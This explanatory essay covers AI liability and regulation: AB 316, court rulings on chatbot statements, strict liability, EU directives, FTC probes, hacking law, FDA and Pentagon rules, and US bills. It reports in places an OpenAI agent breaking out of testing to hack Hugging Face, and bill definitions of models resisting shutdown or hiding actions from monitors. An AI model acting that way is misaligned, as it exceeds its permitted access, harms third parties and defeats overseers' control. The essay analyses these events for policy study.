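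The foreseeability clause was a late addition. While the bill was still a single prohibition, the Assembly committee's analysis suggested that it might stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, said they understood the aim but feared that courts would exclude any evidence about the AI system, including evidence on foreseeability and other people's fault. The final text explicitly protects that evidence. *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, reports that the amendments removed the opposition and that the legislature approved the bill unanimously.

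Supporters argued that whoever profits from an autonomous machine should pay for the harm it does. An AI has no bank account or insurance, so a victim who could blame only the AI would recover nothing. Supporters also wanted to avoid years of legal uncertainty. The institute told the Assembly committee that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability law as a corner shop.

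The industry group Chamber of Progress opposed the bill as premature, because it restricted defendants' arguments before anyone had settled which claims victims could bring. It predicted a flood of lawsuits that would discourage investment. TechNet, another opponent, said the bill risked creating strict liability, under which even careful defendants have to pay. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill left the basis for liability unchanged. Under the final text, victims must still prove every element of their case, which makes TechNet's objection hard to maintain.

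A better criticism is that AB 316 changes very little. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully. Its only example of an attempt was Air Canada, which told a British Columbia tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for falsely promising a customer a discount. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay the customer $812.02. Even so, an explicit rule saves victims the cost of arguing the point, which matters when the defendant can afford much better lawyers.

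The Children's Advocacy Institute compared the bill to the law on dog bites, under which a negligent owner can't shift the blame to the dog. But California makes even careful owners pay for most bites, so the comparison supports a stricter rule than the one the legislature passed.

### Rulings on what AI systems say

Courts have decided few cases about a developer's liability for its own system, and the recent decisions are mixed. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist using ChatGPT had received a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the claim, and OpenAI had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them. Walters had not shown what more a careful developer would have done. The court thought that holding OpenAI negligent just for releasing a system it knew would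 make mistakes would amount to strict liability.

To prove negligence, a victim has to show that the developer could foresee the kind of harm and also identify a reasonable precaution that it left out. OpenAI foresaw that its models would make false statements, but identifying a missed precaution is difficult when nobody knows how to eliminate the problem.

A German court was much less forgiving in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries it shows above search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts Google's argument that users can check the summaries themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The two cases involved different laws and facts. ChatGPT had answered one sceptical journalist, whereas Google places its summaries in front of people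 who may only have wanted a list of links.

Schneier, a security expert who supports the ruling, cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries. With more than 5 trillion searches a year, he calculates, Google would produce 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure is too high if only some searches produce a summary, but even a hundredth of it would be 160 a second, too many for people to check. Google could still limit the system, for example by not summarising accusations against named people. That might have prevented the summary that falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, over which he sued in Ontario.

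In a third case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her pursue claims that the app was a defectively designed product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective.

All three cases concerned statements, whereas an AI agent that deletes files or moves money does damage directly, without anyone having to believe what it says. Schneier would treat such systems as legal agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company is bound by contracts that its human agents sign in its name. This would let customers sue the deployer, but it leaves open how much of the damages the deployer could recover from the developer.

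### The case for and against strict liability

Strict liability removes the difficulty in *Walters*, because the victim doesn't have to identify a precaution that the defendant failed to take. American courts already apply it to certain products, dangerous animals and abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the main difference between the two rules is not how much care they lead people to take. In the plumbing example, a developer would add the $100,000 approval step under either rule. Under negligence, a developer that adds the step is not liable for the remaining $250,000 of damage. Under strict liability, the developer pays for both the step and the damage, a total of $350,000, which is still less than the $500,000 it would pay without the step.

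The two rules can lead a developer to different decisions about whether to run the agent at all. Suppose the agent earns the developer $300,000 a year before the costs of approval and compensation. Under negligence, the developer spends $100,000 on approval and keeps $200,000, while the neighbours lose $250,000. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to compensate the neighbours and would lose $50,000 a year, so it would withdraw the agent, run it in fewer buildings or find a way to make it safer. In negligence cases, courts consider how carefully somebody did something and seldom whether they should have done so much of it. Strict liability is therefore better suited to a debate about limiting autonomy, because a developer deciding how much independence to allow an agent would have to count all the harm that independence causes.

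Strict liability also rewards developers for finding precautions that courts don't know about. If an engineer realised that a cheap sensor could prevent half the remaining floods, a developer facing only negligence claims might not install it, because victims could not blame the developer for omitting a precaution they didn't know existed.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that negligence is a poor fit for AI systems that nobody knows how to make safe. He thinks courts should treat training and deploying the most dangerous systems as abnormally dangerous activities, which would make developers liable for the resulting harm even if they had taken reasonable care. He also notes that no lawsuit can compensate anybody for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or kills the people who would sue.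 He therefore proposes punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. This would give developers a reason to prevent the larger accident, but courts would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not occur, and experts disagree widely about such estimates.

The main economic objection is that developers don't collect all of the benefits of their systems either. Suppose tenants get $200,000 a year of comfort from the plumbing agent beyond what they pay for it. Counting everybody's gains and losses, the agent is worth

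$300,000 + $200,000 − $100,000 − $250,000 = $150,000

a year, yet strict liability would still lead the developer to withdraw it. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a medical system that saves many patients but must pay for each one it harms.

The developer may also be the wrong party to hold liable. If a building manager turns off the approval step to save time, making the developer pay for flood damage gives the manager little reason to turn it back on. Courts could then reduce the developer's share, but that would bring back some of the arguments about fault that strict liability was supposed to avoid. TechNet also warned the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that companies facing heavy and unpredictable liability may not use AI in their products.

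The case for strict liability is strongest where the developer controls the system and the victims are strangers who could not have protected themselves, as when a model breaks out of a test and attacks another company. The case is weaker for a tool that a business has chosen, configured and agreed to supervise.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union holds manufacturers to something close to strict liability when their products harm consumers and other individuals. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

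The directive counts software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts deciding this must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Grodzinsky and colleagues took a similar position, holding designers responsible even for agents that rewrite their own tables.

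Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. A developer can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates that remain within its control. For example, a home-heating agent might be safe in January but learn over the winter to run a boiler too hot. If the developer could have sent an update and didn't, it can't defend itself with the good test results from January. A major change through an update or continued learning can also count as a new release, which could bring an older system under the new rules.

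Developers have one remaining defence based on unpredictability, which lets them escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The company's own ignorance is not enough, and a member state may restrict the defence. A developer might have used this defence for emergent misalignment before researchers described the effect in 2025, but would find that much harder now.

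The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim has shown that this is likely. The presumption matters for learning systems because a victim who had to explain why a neural network did something would nearly always lose.

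However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. A European company in PocketOS's position could not have used it to claim for the loss of its customers' bookings. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Commission had proposed another directive to make negligence claims about AI easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

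Member states have to put the directive into national law by the same date, 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025 that would replace the existing statute. The deadline matters to victims because an individual generally can't sue a private company on the basis of a directive alone. In a country that misses it, judges must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the victim may have to claim compensation from the state for any remaining loss.

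### The FTC under Andrew Ferguson

The United States has no comparable federal law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Rytr, an AI company, sold more than 40 writing tools, one of which could produce unlimited product reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving customers the means to deceive shoppers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, used to be best known in this field for opposing that case.

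Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the tool could write honest reviews as well as false ones, and that the same complaint would apply to pencils and word processors. In his view, the supplier of such a product breaks the law only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive. He also called the FTC's move into AI regulation premature. A fellow commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, pointed out that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the reviews.

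The FTC majority banned Rytr from selling review-writing services for 20 years, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The FTC, chaired by Ferguson, cancelled the ban in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the agency cited President Trump's AI Action Plan and faults in the original complaint.

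Ferguson sounded much tougher on September 25, 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson still opposed new laws for now but said the FTC would enforce existing ones. He complained that companies describe agents as if they were people in order to avoid liability for what the companies themselves caused. If somebody tells a tool to do something and it does, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

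The two positions can be reconciled because they concern different facts. Any deception would have come from Rytr's customers, and the FTC couldn't show that any of them had deceived anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI ran the agents itself, and they caused actual damage. Ferguson's comparison with tools is still too simple, because the agents chose their own method. It works better as a claim about who should answer for an agent than as a description of how agents behave.

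By the end of September the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). Ruberry (2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*) called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began in the summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

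The FTC sent AI giants subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on October 14, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The agency demanded documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and Curi's source said it also plans to make top executives testify. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

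The request for marketing material may be the most revealing part. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to show that it substantially injures consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. The most obvious victim in July, however, was another technology company. Deception could be easier to prove if a company advertised its safeguards as stronger than its own staff knew them to be. But a deception case would punish a company for misdescribing its system's limits, so a developer that made no promises would face less risk.

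### Hacking law and intent

An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, but hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* If an OpenAI employee had done it, prosecutors would have had an obvious statute to use. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026 that reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment with a confession attached if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

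The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI directed the agents to attack another company. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not pursue a charge under the current statute.

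Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argues that the first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it didn't know they would, but that after several incidents, another one is at least "knowing". This is persuasive as an argument that the developer was careless, since a developer that has read about the July incident and still tests hacking agents in an insecure sandbox has foreseen the kind of harm and ignored it. It is less persuasive as an argument that the developer committed the crime, because knowing that an agent might attack someone some day is different from knowing that it is attacking a particular server now. The argument becomes much stronger if staff see an alert and let the agent continue.

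In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using machines that have none. They propose that the law apply objective standards instead, either judging the conduct by what a reasonable person would have done or treating the AI as if it had intended the obvious results of its actions. This seems right for damages, and negligence law already does much the same. Prison sentences would be harder to defend on that basis, since most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind for good reason.

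A California court may soon have to consider this question. On September 29, 2026, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's computer-access law. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group wants no money, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI acknowledges that the incident was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit". The California statute covers anyone who knowingly "causes to be accessed" a computer without permission. This wording fits a company and its agents better than the federal wording does, but the group would still have to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. To obey such an order, OpenAI would have to contain its agents well enough that they never got out. That would be difficult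 to guarantee, and the order would in effect require limits on the agents' access.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, but that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act against their makers' wishes. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, wants to remove that doubt. He is planning a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), and summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". If Congress applied that literally, a victim like Hugging Face would no longer have to prove intent or even carelessness on the company's part.

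## Laws that require limits before any harm occurs

Liability law lets developers choose their own precautions and makes them pay for harm that results from poor choices. Other rules restrict a system before it has harmed anyone. The most detailed of these rules cover particular uses, such as medicine and weapons, where officials can define fairly precisely what a system is for and what would count as failure.

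### Medical software that keeps learning

In the United States, the maker of a medical device reviewed by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety. This rule suits a hip implant better than a learning system, which its maker may want to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress added a section on "predetermined change control plans" to the main US law on medical devices, according to the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024). The section allows the agency to approve future changes together with the device.

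The FDA's current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts, covering the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that radiologists can see the urgent cases first. The company wants to retrain it every three months on images from more hospitals. Its plan might say:

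1. The company will retrain the same model on new X-rays of adults, and the software will go on looking only for collapsed lungs.
2. Staff will test each version on X-rays of collapsed lungs that it has never seen. They will release it only if they can be 95% confident that it finds more than 88% of them, with no increase in false alarms.
3. Retraining could make the software worse on some X-ray machines, so staff will also check the results for each type of machine.

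If a new version finds 915 of 1,000 collapsed lungs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is roughly

0.915 ± 1.96 × √(0.915 × 0.085 / 1,000) ≈ 0.915 ± 0.017

The lower end is 89.8%, so the version passes this test. If the company had tested the software on only 200 X-rays and it had found 183, the success rate would be the same, but the lower end would be 87.6% and the company could not release the version.

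| What the company wants to do | What the plan allows |
|---|---|
| Release a retrained version that passes every test | Release without a new application |
| Release a version that does worse on one type of machine | No release; the old version stays in use |
| Make the software look for pneumonia too | Nothing, because this is a new purpose and needs a new application |
| Let the software retrain itself every night | Nothing, unless the FDA first authorises a plan for automatic updates |

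The plan restricts what the software may learn to do, but not how well it may perform. The software could improve until it finds 99% of collapsed lungs and still comply. The FDA calls its guidance non-binding, so a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

This method works only if the manufacturer can list the useful changes in advance, which is easy for software with one job. The maker of a general-purpose agent could hardly list everything the next round of training might teach it. But a hospital that used such an agent only to book appointments could write a plan for that job and keep the agent away from everything else.

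### Human judgment over the use of force

The US Defense Department restricts autonomy in weapons through an internal policy, Directive 3000.09 (*Autonomy in weapon systems*), which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This doesn't mean that a person has to approve every shot. The Pentagon distinguishes three kinds of weapons, as Just Security explains. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. An operator-supervised weapon does the same while a person watches and can stop it.

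The right amount of judgment therefore depends on the circumstances. If several missiles are seconds away from a warship, nobody has time to approve each shot, so a commander may exercise judgment by deciding when to turn on the ship's defences and what they may shoot at. The same arrangement would be reckless for a drone in a crowded city. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as it had been in 2012. The flexibility helps the navy but makes it hard for outsiders to show that a particular weapon breaks the rule.

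The directive's other requirements are more concrete. Developers must test a weapon thoroughly under realistic conditions and retest its software after changes. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces start using them. DoD ManTech says the 2023 revision clarified this requirement. The department can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

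An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. The directive also excludes "cyberspace capabilities", so it would not cover an AI agent that attacked an enemy's computers. Because it is the department's own policy, a later defense secretary could change it without asking Congress.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many more uses. Its strictest design requirements are for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants, helps decide who gets a loan or controls the safety of certain products. For example, a company would have to meet these requirements if it sold software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs and learns from which ones each employer hires.

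The seller would have to design the software so that a recruiter can understand its limitations, notice when it behaves oddly, overrule a ranking and stop the system. The seller would also have to help recruiters stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. The employer would have to choose an overseer with suitable training and enough authority to intervene. These duties are sensible, but people with the power to object don't always use it, as Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts showed.

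The act also covers what the software learns after it is sold. Suppose managers tend to reject people who took time off to look after children, so the software learns to rank such applicants lower. Fewer of them then get interviews and jobs, and learning from the new hiring records reinforces the software's low rankings. The seller must design the software to prevent this kind of feedback loop, or to reduce the risk as far as possible.

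A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment of whether it complies with the act. A change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as substantial if the seller specified it in advance and covered it in the original assessment. The FDA's approach is similar. For example, the seller might specify that the software may adjust how much weight it gives to experience, within a stated range. If the seller later offered the software for deciding which workers to dismiss, it would need a new assessment.

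None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls the new timetable for high-risk systems the most important change in practice. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that the EU wanted technical standards and other support to be ready before enforcement began.

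| Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Not using AI for forbidden purposes, such as social scoring | Applies since February 2025 |
| Documenting general-purpose models, and testing and reducing the risks of the most powerful ones | Applies since August 2025 |
| Marking AI-generated content in a form that software can read | Applies since December 2, 2026 |
| Human oversight and control of learning in stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
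| The same duties for AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |

Besides relaxing the act, the omnibus banned more uses of AI and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models matter most to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The threshold only determines which developers have these extra duties, and a company that meets them may train a model using a hundred times as many calculations.

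### State laws on frontier models

American states have been free to regulate frontier models because Congress has declined to stop them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws aimed at the largest developers.

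| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; do not punish whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Disclosure duties similar to the other two, plus an independent audit every year |

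The dates and duties for California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

None of these laws limits how capable or autonomous a model may be. A developer could train a model far better at hacking than Astra, publish the documents, report any incidents on time and comply with all three. New York came closest to setting a limit. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped this rule in amendments agreed with the governor.

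Publishing a framework still binds a large developer to some extent, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. If a company promises in its framework to halt development at some threshold and then carries on, California's attorney general can seek a fine. The company can avoid this by changing the promise first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since SB 53 counts only companies with more than $500 million in revenue as large developers. Bad publicity from breaking the promise would probably cost the company more than the fine.

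Audits could make evasion harder. An auditor in Illinois might notice, for example, that a company had run its dangerous-capability tests on a model with weaker tools than customers would get. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework can't do much if the framework requires too little.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, published by the senator's office, presents this as one of the bill's main purposes. The protection covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law, they may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers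 must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't include outside assessors such as METR. A safety researcher who gave METR confidential evidence of a serious danger might therefore have no protection under the law, though they could safely have sent it to the attorney general. Other laws or the company's agreement with METR might help, but the researcher would need a lawyer to find out. Lawmakers could fix much of this by adding to the list any assessor the company has engaged.

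### The White House Accord

The federal government has mostly relied on agreements with AI companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord's name should not be read as a response to the campaign for a ban on superintelligence.

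A White House task force then set deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start work about a month before anyone has settled what they should check. This gap may not matter much if they spend January learning how a company operates, but a company could use the month to negotiate a narrow contract and then resist widening it.

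Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Congress created that power for foreign trade, and no statute specifies how dangerous a model must be before the government uses it this way.

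### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed clearer powers, but none of the main proposals has become law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

| Bill | Limit it would impose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers must be able to shut their systems down | Introduced in the House on July 23 |
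| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation, with a government power to block dangerous models | Original bill proposed on July 23; revised version since put forward |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards, and possibly limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence and on systems with listed "precursor" traits | Introduced in September |

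The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse. Its supporters would have to introduce it again.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off individual users and shut the whole system down. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these three steps. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. The act would not restrict what a model can do or how long it runs on its own.

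The bill defines an incident as, among other things, a model interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage in a way nobody intended. But the definition covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company could argue that the government had no power to intervene. The better reading is that an attack on another company's live systems is no longer part of a test, but Congress could easily make that explicit. Shutting down a model also wouldn't stop other people from running their own copies if the company has published its weights.

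A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, the bill's sponsor, argues that companies able to shut down their agents "will ship faster" because customers will trust them with more important work. That may be true of customers such as hospitals and banks. If so, the bill might lead to more autonomous systems, though each would be easier to shut down.

**Outside evaluation and approval.** The original FRONTIER Act, proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin with Lori Trahan among its cosponsors, would have required audits and incident reports depending on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her version with the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the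 Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan's version is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the burden on the developer, who would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator had doubts about a model as good at hacking as Astra, it could withhold approval. If the regulator instead had only the power to block releases, officials would have to act before the release and justify stopping it. But a rule about releases would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because that began inside OpenAI.

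**Limits on the pace of progress.** The SAFE AI Act, proposed by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the bill would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

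The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI, a federal centre for AI standards, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this power would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. The draft thus provides for limits on both intelligence and autonomy, and lets officials decide how strict each should be.

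Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. At that rate, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to. Regulators need time to hire evaluators and write standards, but Congress could apply the simplest requirements, such as human oversight of AI research, much sooner.

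Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with listed precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would make current systems illegal. Supporters of a pause might welcome that, but people who want to stop only future superintelligence would need a shorter list of traits. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Sanders is still urging both a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

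### Whether an American limit would help China

The most common objection to a legal cap is that restraint by one country achieves nothing if its rivals continue. If American companies had to stop at some level of capability, Chinese companies could catch up and then build the more dangerous systems.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a US limit would slow China too. Chinese companies improve their models partly by distillation, which means training them on the answers of better models, and they could also steal American models and methods. If American companies progressed more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

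This reply gives better reason to think that China would struggle to overtake American companies than that it would struggle to catch up. A company a year behind can keep copying existing models, whatever limits American law puts on new ones. Once it catches up, it has nobody left to copy and has to make every further advance itself. Under a cap, the United States could therefore lose much of its lead without China getting far ahead, at least for a while. How long that lasts depends on how much of China's progress is its own, which outsiders can only estimate.

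The objection is therefore stronger against a permanent cap in one country than against a temporary slowdown. Lifland and colleagues would start with domestic rules and then try to extend them through an international agreement. They describe these proposals as less polished than their earlier plan, in which countries reached an agreement first. Starting at home would give inspectors a chance to learn how to measure capability and computing power at companies that have to admit them, before they inspect reluctant foreign companies.
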